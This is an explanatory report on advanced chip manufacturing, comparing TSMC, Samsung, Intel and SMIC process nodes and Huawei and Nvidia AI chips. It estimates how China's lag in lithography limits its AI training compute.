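# The Lag in Advanced Chip Manufacturing and How It Limits AI Training Compute

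## Process nodes, AI chips and who can make what

Training an AI model takes so much arithmetic that the largest projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call the total number of operations the training compute. One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of the most advanced of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

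A developer or country that cannot buy from such factories has to use chips made with older processes. These chips do less arithmetic with the same amount of silicon and electricity. China is the largest case. The United States and several allies restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so Chinese chip designers depend heavily on domestic factories that trail TSMC by years. How much training compute China loses as a result, and how much of it China can recover, depends on how factories make chips.

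### What a process node is

A chip begins as a patch on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy think tank IAPS, describes the cycle that follows. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, a kind of stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and the factory etches away the material under them. Hundreds of such steps build up the transistors, the switches that do the computing, and then the layers of metal wire that connect them. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies.

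A process node is one generation of this whole recipe. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm). The number once tracked the length of a part of the transistor, but Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* points out that it stopped doing so more than a decade ago. The names now only mark the order of the generations.

The features on a chip are much larger than the name of its process suggests. Intel's 18A, whose name stands for 1.8 nm, has transistor gates 50 nm apart and its finest wires 32 nm apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. A teardown laboratory at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis cut open a Huawei phone processor to measure N+3, a process from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports gates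 57 nm apart and the finest wires 32.5 nm apart. The 18A processors that Intel has shipped use a looser wire spacing of 36 nm, so SMIC's 7 nm-class process is ahead of them on that one dimension. The laboratory calls the comparison cherry-picked, because these wires only run inside the smallest circuit blocks. SMIC doesn't use nanometre labels, and Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* suggests that this may be to avoid provoking further sanctions. Analysts variously place N+3 in the 7 nm, 6 nm and 5 nm classes.

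Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better measure. Comparing densities still requires a standard mix of circuits, because some circuits pack more tightly than others. STEEL Team and colleagues use the Bohr metric, which averages the densities of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a larger storage element (weighted 40%). The area of each circuit depends mainly on the spacing of the gates and the height of the rows in which designers lay out the circuits. N+3 and TSMC's N6, an older process, have the same gate spacing of 57 nm. N+3's rows are 5% shorter (228 nm against 240 nm), and its density is 5% higher (113.4 MTr/mm² against 107.7).

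Real chips fall short of such figures. Part of every die is memory, and memory cells have shrunk less than logic from one node to the next. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* found that the A14, Apple's first chip on TSMC's N5 process, was well below the density TSMC advertised, largely for this reason.

Smaller transistors let a designer fit more arithmetic units into the same area, and each switch takes less energy. According to TSMC's own figures, reported by Jacobs in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, N2 runs 10% to 15% faster than the earlier N3E at the same power, or uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and fits 15% to 20% more transistors into the same area. Some of this gain comes from redesigning the transistor rather than shrinking it. In N2 the gate, which turns the current on and off, completely surrounds the channel,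 and this reduces leakage. Intel's 18A makes the same change and also moves the power wires to the back of the wafer (Intel, 2026). Because the gain from each generation is modest, a factory falls seriously behind only when it misses several in a row.

### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip sold by Nvidia or Huawei is a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI, in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip roadmap, describes three main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic and is the part whose performance depends on the process node. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside the logic die, holds the model's data and delivers it quickly. The interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of tiny copper wires, lies underneath both and carries data between them far faster than a circuit board could.

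Lithography machines can expose only a limited area at once, which caps a die at about 850 mm². To make a larger chip, designers put several dies side by side on one interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two dies of nearly the maximum size with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950, the company's main AI chip for 2026, has two logic dies of only about 400 mm² each.

An AI chip's logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging come from separate industries. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM, using memory processes with their own sequence of generations. TSMC makes the logic dies and assembles the packages for most designers. A country can therefore lag by different amounts in logic, memory and packaging, and the scarcest part limits how many chips it can finish.

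### Printing with deep and extreme ultraviolet light

The logic nodes a factory can run depend mostly on the machines that print the patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which can print much finer lines in one exposure. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

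A factory with only DUV can still make features too fine for a single exposure by multi-patterning, which means building one layer through several patterning steps. SMIC reached the density of N+3 this way, but the method needs more masks and more processing, and creates more chances of misalignment.

### Who makes what in late 2026

Only three companies make 2 nm-class chips. Samsung began around mid-2025, Intel in November and TSMC in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* puts Samsung's contract chipmaking revenue at about one-eleventh of TSMC's, and its 2 nm yield (the share of dies that work) near 55%. Even so, Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC's 2 nm lines are short of capacity, according to Lee (2026) in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for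 Samsung, but Yield Is Key*.

SMIC was still the only company in China mass-producing 7 nm-class logic in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency* reported that Hua Hong, the country's second-largest chipmaker, planned to start a 7 nm line at its Huali business in Shanghai, with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The plant's best process until then was 22 nm-class, and such a large jump would be easier to explain if Huali had help. Reuters' sources mention Huawei, while STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali at the government's direction. Hua Hong's listed arm has since acquired 97.5% of Huali, according to Chen (2026) in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition,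 state parent raises stake*.

The table's densities for the three 2 nm-class processes are estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights. Tom's Hardware published them in *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* before the processes reached volume production.

| Manufacturer | Process | Position in late 2026 | Lithography | Density (MTr/mm²) | Density given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | N2 | In volume production since the end of 2025 | EUV | 313 | Tom's Hardware |
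| TSMC | N3P | Process for Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin | EUV | about 224 | Epoch AI |
| TSMC | N6 | Mature process, here for comparison | EUV on some layers | about 108 | STEEL Team and colleagues |
| Samsung (South Korea) | SF2 | In mass production since 2025 | EUV | 231 | Tom's Hardware |
| Intel (United States) | 18A | In production since November 2025 | EUV | 238 | Tom's Hardware |
| SMIC (China) | N+3 | In mass production, the densest Chinese process | DUV only | about 113 | STEEL Team and colleagues |
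| Hua Hong (China) | 7 nm class | First production planned for the end of 2026 | DUV only | – | – |

Small differences between rows mean little unless the figures come from the same source. TechInsights estimates 238 MTr/mm² for Intel's 18A, whereas STEEL Team and colleagues put N+3 at 38% below 18A, which implies only about 184 for 18A. The near-tie between N+3 and N6 is reliable because one laboratory measured both in the same way. The twofold gap between N3P and N+3 is too large to be explained by a disagreement like the one over 18A, though the second digit of the ratio is unreliable.

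N3P is also a fairer reference than N2 for AI chips, which have usually arrived on a node some time after phones. In the third quarter of 2026, the 2 nm class made up only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 33% for the 3 nm class and 28% for the 5 nm class, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*.

### Three ways to state the lag

Chip specifications list a peak speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the chip can perform per second. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles this speed. To compare chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs 1,979 trillion such operations per second. (For one older Huawei chip that does not support 8-bit arithmetic, it compares 16-bit speeds.) Huawei's Ascend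 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100e. The unit ignores memory, networking and software. Huawei's less mature software probably makes its chips perform worse in practice than their H100e figures suggest, but the company compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth and is arguably most competitive in linking large numbers of chips.

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia can be measured in time, transistor density or total output. Huawei is three to four years behind. Its best chip of 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of one that Nvidia first shipped in 2022. TSMC's N3P process has twice the transistor density of SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026, about 25 times as much as Huawei's 880,000.

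A four-year lag and a sevenfold difference in chip speed describe the same gap. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which comes to a factor of 6.6 over four years. Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia also makes about four times as many chips, and multiplying the two ratios gives roughly the gap in output. That gap looks smaller when measured in years. By the figures in the IAPS primer, Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, three times as many as in 2023. Huawei's output for 2026 falls between Nvidia's for those two years, which puts Huawei two to three years behind.

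The density ratio is the smallest of the three, and it leaves out most of what separates the chips on sale today. TSMC makes Blackwell on a 5 nm-family process, which is much less dense than N3P, yet the B300 still leads by nearly seven to one. About a factor of two comes from its larger dies, and the rest from density, circuit design, clock speed and a bigger power budget. But density also limits what Huawei can do next. Epoch AI estimates that Rubin, which uses N3P, will widen the gap per chip to about 17.5 times in 2027, while Huawei's designs remain on N+3.

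Measuring the lag in years is useful for estimating when one side will reach a given point. The ratio of the two sides' total compute matters more for comparing how large a model each can train today, although several other factors affect how total compute translates into a training run.

### From chips to training compute

The compute that goes into one model is a product of five terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time × share given to one run

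Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The last term is included because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If it gives half of them to one run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the run performs about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips half as fast would halve this total, which the developer could restore by doubling any other term.

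Developers can substitute one of these terms for another, so an older process does not necessarily mean proportionally less training. The IAPS primer cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an estimated 10,000 chips in 2020 and GPT-4 on a reported 25,000 newer ones. It has since planned a cluster of 400,000.

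The process node directly affects peak speed, through the number of transistors on a die and the energy each one uses. It also affects the number of working chips, through yield. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without a defect falls exponentially as die area grows. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone dies intact would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same formula, a 400 mm² die would yield about 35%. A design that needs 400 mm² on one process needs 800 mm² on a process half as dense, so each wafer holds half as many dies and the share that work drops from 35% to 12%. The factory ends up with roughly one-sixth as many working chips, before counting any extra defects from multi-patterning. Huawei probably chose small dies for the Ascend 950 to avoid this loss, at the expense of speed per chip.

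The developer chooses the running time and the share given to one run, and the node does not affect either. Utilisation depends mostly on software and networking. The node affects it only indirectly, because a developer with weaker chips must connect more of them, and the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data.

The number of chips also depends on much besides the logic process. In 2026, the supply of HBM limits Huawei's production more tightly than SMIC's logic manufacturing does. Developers can also import or rent foreign-made chips, use stockpiled ones, and keep old chips running longer.

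## What an older process costs in speed, power and money

An AI chip made on an older process is slower because fewer arithmetic units fit on each die, and because each operation takes more energy, which makes the chip reach its power limit sooner.

### How smaller transistors make chips faster

A chip's peak speed is the product of three quantities:

operations per second = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

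The number of units depends on transistor density, and their clock speed depends largely on power. A transistor that switches has to charge or discharge a small electrical load, its capacitance, and the energy this takes rises with the square of the voltage. Most of a busy chip's power draw follows from that:

power ≈ capacitance switched per cycle × voltage² × clock cycles per second

Smaller transistors have less capacitance and can often work at a slightly lower voltage. Each operation then takes less energy, so a chip with a fixed power budget can do more operations per second.

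On any node, designers can also trade speed for efficiency, because transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, describes a 5 nm test chip that runs at 152 MHz at 0.46 volts and 1,760 MHz at 1.05 volts. Going from the lowest voltage to the highest makes the chip almost 12 times as fast, but by the formula each operation takes about five times the energy. A designer stuck on an older process can therefore regain efficiency by running more silicon at a lower voltage. That takes more wafers for the same speed, which is a poor trade for a country short of advanced wafers.

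Density has improved much more than energy use. The estimates below, all relative to 12 nm, come from *Defying Moore*, a study of specialised AI chips in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*.

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
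| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

On these figures, a 3 nm die holds seven times as many transistors as a 12 nm die of the same size, but the same circuit draws 43% as much power at 3 nm as at 12 nm. A full 3 nm die would therefore draw about three times as much power as the 12 nm die, even at the same clock speed. The last two columns are rough. The study cites equations that cover nodes only down to 7 nm, plus a 2019 news article about Apple's chips. It also puts the density gain from 7 nm to 3 nm at 2.9-fold, compared with about 2.1-fold between TSMC's N6 and N3P.

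Moving a chip one step, from 7 nm to 5 nm, cuts its power use by 30% at the same speed or makes it 15% faster at the same power, according to *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Two such steps would halve the energy, so a design on SMIC's 7 nm-class N+3 should need roughly twice as much energy as the same design on TSMC's N3P.

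A finer logic process does little to reduce the energy a chip spends moving data. In Dally's figures for an old 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one from external memory takes 640 picojoules. Memory on the logic die also barely shrinks any more. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* notes that TSMC and Intel claim their 2 nm-class processes increase this memory's density by just under 20%, after a long period with little progress.

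### The node's share of past progress

Between 2012 and 2024, the peak speed of Nvidia's best chip on low-precision arithmetic rose about 5,000-fold. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) divides the gain into five factors. Shorter number formats contributed 32×, more complex instructions 12.5×, sparsity 2×, larger dies 2×, and better processes, from 28 nm down to 4 nm, only 3×. These multiply to 4,800. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the process accounts for about 13% of the growth. In a 2023 talk on the thousandfold gain up to the H100, Dally attributed 2.5× to the process, which is also about 13% on that scale.

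Shorter formats help so much because the energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The Next Platform, a trade publication, gives a 16-fold saving for the move from 32 bits to 8. Complex instructions save energy by doing more work per instruction. Fetching and decoding any instruction uses about 30 picojoules. A simple 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead used to be 20 times the energy of the calculation itself. Nvidia's tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one instruction, use 110 picojoules on each such calculation, which reduces the overhead to 22%.

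Dally's breakdown probably understates the contribution of the manufacturing process. Denser transistors made room for tensor cores, and the 3× for process does not seem to include this. The 5,000-fold gain also assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, which skips half the multiplications in models with zeros in a suitable pattern. For training with 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, the remaining factors multiply to 1,200, and the process share rises to about 15%. The Next Platform divides the earlier thousandfold gain differently, crediting number formats with only 4× and chip architecture with 100×, but agrees on 2.5× for process and clock speed together.

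The node can still be a large part of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, even though it accounts for a small share of past progress. Huawei has already copied number formats and tensor units. The white paper for the Ascend 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, lists 1,784 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 486 trillion on 16-bit ones, according to Lockwood in *Ascend 910*. When both companies use the same methods, the gains cancel out, and Nvidia keeps the advantage of a newer process, which Huawei cannot copy. Number formats also have little room left to improve. Dally does not expect them to go much below 4 bits, because accuracy starts to suffer.

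### The 2020 CSET cost model

*AI Chips*, Khan and Mann's 2020 report for CSET, estimates the financial cost of using an older node. They priced a hypothetical processor with 90.7 billion transistors that would cover 610 mm² on TSMC's 5 nm process, according to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*. The table shows their 2020 prices. Its middle row follows from the other two and shows that the model holds the number of transistors constant rather than the area.

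| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

The wafer price is the factory's annual equipment depreciation plus all other costs, including profit. At every node the other costs are three times the depreciation, so the prices depend on a single estimate of depreciation. Older factories have less equipment value left to depreciate, which makes their wafers look cheap.

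The silicon alone costs 39% more at 16/12 nm than at 5 nm, while at 7 nm it costs slightly less than at 5 nm. But if yields are similar, the 16/12 nm version would cover about 3,600 mm², more than four dies of the maximum size, and even the 7 nm version would not fit on one. The buyer would get several chips that have to exchange data, and the silicon price does not account for that exchange.

Design adds $108 to the 5 nm chip, and packaging and testing add $80, for a total of $426. After that, electricity is the largest cost. CSET concludes that older AI chips bring overall costs and slowdowns "at least an order of magnitude greater" than the newest ones. Buteau's *Compute is not a commodity* summarises what appears to be the same model and gives a ratio of 33 between leading and trailing nodes. That ratio presumably refers to much older processes, because *Defying Moore* estimates that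 power differs by only about 2.3 times between 12 nm and 5 nm.

The conclusion also depends on comparing the electricity bill with the price of a $426 chip. Nvidia's B300 sells for about $40,000, nearly a hundred times as much. Profit margins explain part of this, but AI chips also contain parts that are far more expensive than those assumed in the model. At $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses as a conservative price for smuggled HBM, 144 GB of memory for one chip would cost about $2,200. Factories have become more expensive too. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion at TSMC's newest nodes, up from roughly $16 billion at N5, and that new nodes no longer reliably make transistors cheaper.

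### Can specialised 12 nm chips keep up?

*Defying Moore* argues that good design can make up for an old process. The study first models how much an unchanged design gains from a finer process on a die of about 800 mm². It splits running time into shares (r) for arithmetic (c), waiting for memory bandwidth (bw) and other delays (l), each with its own speed-up (s):

speed-up = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

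Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because density rises 6.7 times and clock speed about 2.2 times. Memory does not speed up, because designers can attach the same HBM to a 12 nm chip. For language models, the study's assumed split of running time on the 12 nm chip is 64% arithmetic, 26% memory and 10% other delays. The other delays shrink with the square root of the increase in density, so the overall speedup is 1 / (0.044 + 0.26 + 0.039), or 2.9×. Going from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a speedup of only 1.45×.

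These low figures depend on the share of time spent on memory. The formula should use shares from the slower chip, but the study's 64% comes from a hypothetical 3 nm chip. On Nvidia's V100, a real 12 nm chip, the study measured 72% arithmetic and 25% memory for BERT, a language model from 2018. With those shares, the speed-up is 3.2×. BERT is also tiny by 2026 standards, and developers organise large training runs around big matrix multiplications that reuse each number many times. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory 10%, the formula would give a speed-up of 6.2× from 12 nm to 3 nm and 2.3× from 7 nm to 3 nm.

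The study then simulates Galileo, a 12 nm chip designed only for neural networks. Galileo leaves out parts that a general-purpose graphics processor needs, such as its large register files, and sends data directly to the units that will use it. One version matches the peak speed of Nvidia's 7 nm A100 on a die of 498 mm² instead of 840 mm². In simulation, it trains a set of standard benchmark models 2.2 times as fast as the A100 because its arithmetic units spend less time idle. It also uses about a sixth of the energy.

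The study compares a larger version with the H100, which is made on a 5 nm-family process. Matching the H100's peak speed of 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second would require more than the maximum die area, so the larger version is designed for 590 trillion. It still trains the benchmarks 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average, but it is slower on BERT, where the H100 switches to 8-bit numbers.

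Nobody has built either version of Galileo, and the comparison with the H100 favors Galileo. The study uses a 350-watt H100, but the 700-watt version reaches 989 trillion operations per second, 31% more, which would probably erase a 10% lead. Galileo has 32 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB, and the tests cover only a single machine. Both versions of Galileo would run at 2.4 GHz on a 12 nm process, while Dally's 5 nm test chip peaked at 1.76 GHz. *Defying Moore* also lists software as a significant hurdle for any new design.

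A company with access to 3 nm can specialise its chips too. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) describes an automated program that designs small chips for running AI on devices and optimises the design for each node. Even with this optimisation, throughput rises with each finer process. The 3 nm design draws the most power, 51 watts, because it has the most units, but it also does the most operations per watt. Better design can therefore bring an older chip level with today's graphics processors, but not with an equally specialised chip on a newer node. For a 7 nm-class factory competing with a 3 nm one, the loss from the process alone is probably about a factor of two.

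### Huawei's and Nvidia's chips in 2026

The gap between real chips is larger. Huawei scheduled the Ascend 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, for the last quarter of 2026. The table compares it with two Nvidia chips made on 5 nm-family processes. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

| | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | 2026 (scheduled) | 2022 | 2025 |
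| Speed on 8-bit numbers | 1.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Speed on 4-bit numbers | 2.0 | not supported | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Price | about $20,000 (assumed) | about $34,000 | about $40,000 |

The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend on 4-bit numbers, but it costs twice as much, so its lead per dollar is about 3.4×. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, 0.2 GB/s. Bandwidth matters most for running finished models, because a chip that generates text has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Training depends more on arithmetic, usually on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The gap is somewhat smaller on 8-bit numbers. Dally's slides imply that the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, performs about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, five times the Ascend's speed.

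The process explains less than half of the 6.75× gap on a logarithmic scale. The B300 has about 2.1 times the Ascend's logic area, so the gap per unit of logic area is 3.2×. The B300's process is less than twice as dense as N+3, so at least 1.6× must come from circuit design, clock speed and a larger power budget. Huawei could in principle improve all of these without better lithography.

The figures per dollar are less certain than the speeds. Epoch AI assumes a price for the Ascend. That price is plausible, since a card with the cheaper 950PR reportedly sells for about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Nvidia's high margins also make its chips look less cost-effective than they would at production cost. The Ascend's advertised speed may be optimistic too. The white-paper figure for the 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT,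 is 11% lower, and using it would widen the gap on 4-bit numbers to about 7.6×.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's lag of three to four years to last until at least 2030. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, but the second, the Ascend 970, should use a process only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. The 970 is due in late 2028 and would approach Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. By 2028, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra should be 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960, Huawei's main chip for that year. Bandwidth parity is also unlikely to last, because Nvidia's Rubin already has 22 TB/s and Huawei plans 14.4 TB/s for the 970.

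### Does cheap electricity offset an older node?

If the main drawback of older chips is wasted energy, a country with cheap and abundant power might lose little by using them. Dally's slides list a server with eight H100s at 11.3 kW, or 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the server's other parts. Servers rarely draw their full rated power, so 1.4 kW is a reasonable average even with the building's cooling included. At that rate, each chip uses about 12,300 kWh a year, which costs about $860 at 7 cents per kWh. That is 2.5% of the H100's purchase price, which Epoch AI puts at $34,000.

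A chip that needs three times the H100's energy per operation would use 36,800 kWh a year for the same work, at a cost of about $2,600. That is $1,700 a year more than the H100, or about $8,600 over five years, a quarter of the H100's price. Three times is a pessimistic assumption for Huawei. Its Atlas 350 card draws 600 watts for 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.75 picojoules per operation, which is 2.1 times the 0.35 picojoules of the 700-watt H100. The ratio is likely to be higher against newer chips, since Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

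Electricity at a third of the price, about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cancel the higher running cost but not cover the price of the additional chips. To match one $40,000 B300 on 4-bit numbers, a developer needs 6.75 Ascend 950DTs, which cost $135,000. If each draws 1.2 kW, twice the Atlas 350's rating to allow for the server and cooling, together they use about $5,000 of electricity a year at 7 cents. Even free power would save only $25,000 over five years, roughly a quarter of the $95,000 difference in purchase price. Electricity would matter more if Huawei sold its chips near production cost, as in the CSET model.

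The amount of power a developer can get matters more than its price. A 1 GW site can run about 714,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each. Its electricity costs $613 million a year, while the chips cost about $24 billion. With older-node chips that need three times the energy for the same computation, the site provides the compute of only 238,000 H100s. Where new power connections are scarce, an older node therefore cuts the site's compute by two-thirds. A developer that can get 3 GW avoids this loss by paying an extra $1.2 billion a year for electricity, about 5% of what the H100s cost.

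Even with enough power, China would still need the chips. Matching 714,000 H100s takes about 1.4 million Ascend 950s, nearly as many as the 1.5 million AI chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's entire output for the year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would draw only about 3.7 GW, even at three times the H100's energy per operation. More power plants would let China run every chip it has, but would not make up for a shortage of chips.

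## Making advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet light

China's supply of advanced chips depends on how far its factories can push deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. SMIC already prints features much finer than one DUV exposure can resolve. Doing so requires extra processing on every wafer and lowers yield, and the yield loss is much worse for large AI dies than for small phone chips.

### Double and quadruple patterning

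The finest pattern that one exposure can print depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture of the lens, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion lithography, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With 193 nm light, the smallest possible pitch is then 71.5 nm, though factories only get a little under 80 nm in practice. For an EUV machine with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, the limit is 20.5 nm. The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is above the limit for a single EUV exposure but far below the limit for a single DUV exposure.

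Factories get below the DUV limit with self-aligned double patterning. For wires 40 nm apart, it works like this:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin, even film, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces. A thin wall, called a spacer, remains on each side of every mandrel.
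4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the spacers are 40 nm apart.
5. The factory etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first set of spacers as mandrels. If the original mandrels are 130 nm apart, the first round produces lines 65 nm apart and the second produces lines 32.5 nm apart.

Both methods produce only long parallel lines. Circuits need wires that start and stop, so the factory exposes the wafer again with masks that mark where to cut the lines. Each of these masks requires another pass through a lithography machine. If a layer needs one exposure for the mandrels and two for the cuts, the wafer makes three passes, with several rounds of deposition and etching in between, while EUV would need only one pass. A factory with a fixed number of machines therefore finishes fewer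 wafers a month.

The cuts also have to be placed accurately. If lines and gaps are equally wide, a cut can be off by at most a quarter of the pitch and still cover its own line without touching either neighbour. That limit is 20 nm at an 80 nm pitch but only about 8 nm at a 32.5 nm pitch, and any error in the size of the cut reduces it further. Each added step can also ruin some dies. If a process adds 30 steps and each one leaves 99% of the dies intact, only 74% would remain intact after all 30.

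DUV-only production is still workable. TSMC's original 7 nm process, N7, and Intel's 10 nm generation both worked without EUV. But N+3 goes further than N7 did. Its finest wires are 19% closer together than those of N6, an improved version of N7 that did not tighten the spacings.

### What the Kirin 9030 teardown found

The first N+3 chip on sale was the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the process in December 2025. In June 2026, STEEL Team and colleagues published a more detailed analysis comparing a Kirin 9030 Pro with a MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. They cut thin slices through both chips and measured them under an electron microscope.

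The laboratory inferred how SMIC printed each layer from the spacings visible in the slices. The finest wires have a spacing of 32.5 nm, which is too small for double patterning and suggests quadruple patterning. Their widths also alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with a process in which film thickness sets the position of each line. The next two wiring layers have spacings of 38 and 40 nm, consistent with double patterning. The corresponding layers in N6 need no more than double patterning.

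The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current, were harder to interpret. In the processor cores they were 32 nm apart, but with irregular gaps that seemed to require an unusual mandrel pattern. The laboratory then found a block of memory with a different arrangement of fins. A single grid of mandrels 128 nm apart, with that spacing divided by four, explains both arrangements.

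SMIC also saved area through circuit layout. N+3 places the electrical contact directly on top of the gate, while N6 puts it to one side. N+3 also uses only two fins per transistor and leaves a single narrow break between neighbouring circuits. Together with the tight wiring, these choices make N+3 slightly denser than N6. But TechInsights found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

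A chip's efficiency depends on the voltage its transistors need to reach a given speed, so a denser chip is not necessarily more efficient. Some of the area savings reduce speed, because a transistor with two fins passes less current than one with three. N6 offers designers three-fin circuits for the parts of a chip that have to be fast, but the laboratory found only two-fin circuits in the Kirin.

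The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, which makes it 5.4 times as efficient. The manufacturing process explains only part of this gap, because Apple has better core designs as well as a newer node. A comparison with Apple's M1, a 2020 chip on TSMC's N5, partly separates the effects of design and process. At a similar 4.5 watts, the M1's fast core does 57% more work than Huawei's. It does 35% more per clock cycle, mostly because of its design, and the remaining factor of 1.16 comes from a higher clock speed. For an AI chip made on the Kirin's process, needing about twice as much energy as on TSMC's N3P is therefore more plausible than needing five times as much.

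The gains over Huawei's previous phone chip, made on SMIC's N+2 process, were also uneven. The mid-sized cores shrank by 22%, but their integer performance per watt fell by 7%. The smallest cores became 45% more efficient. Neither kind of core could hold its rated top speed, which suggests that heat, power or stability limited them.

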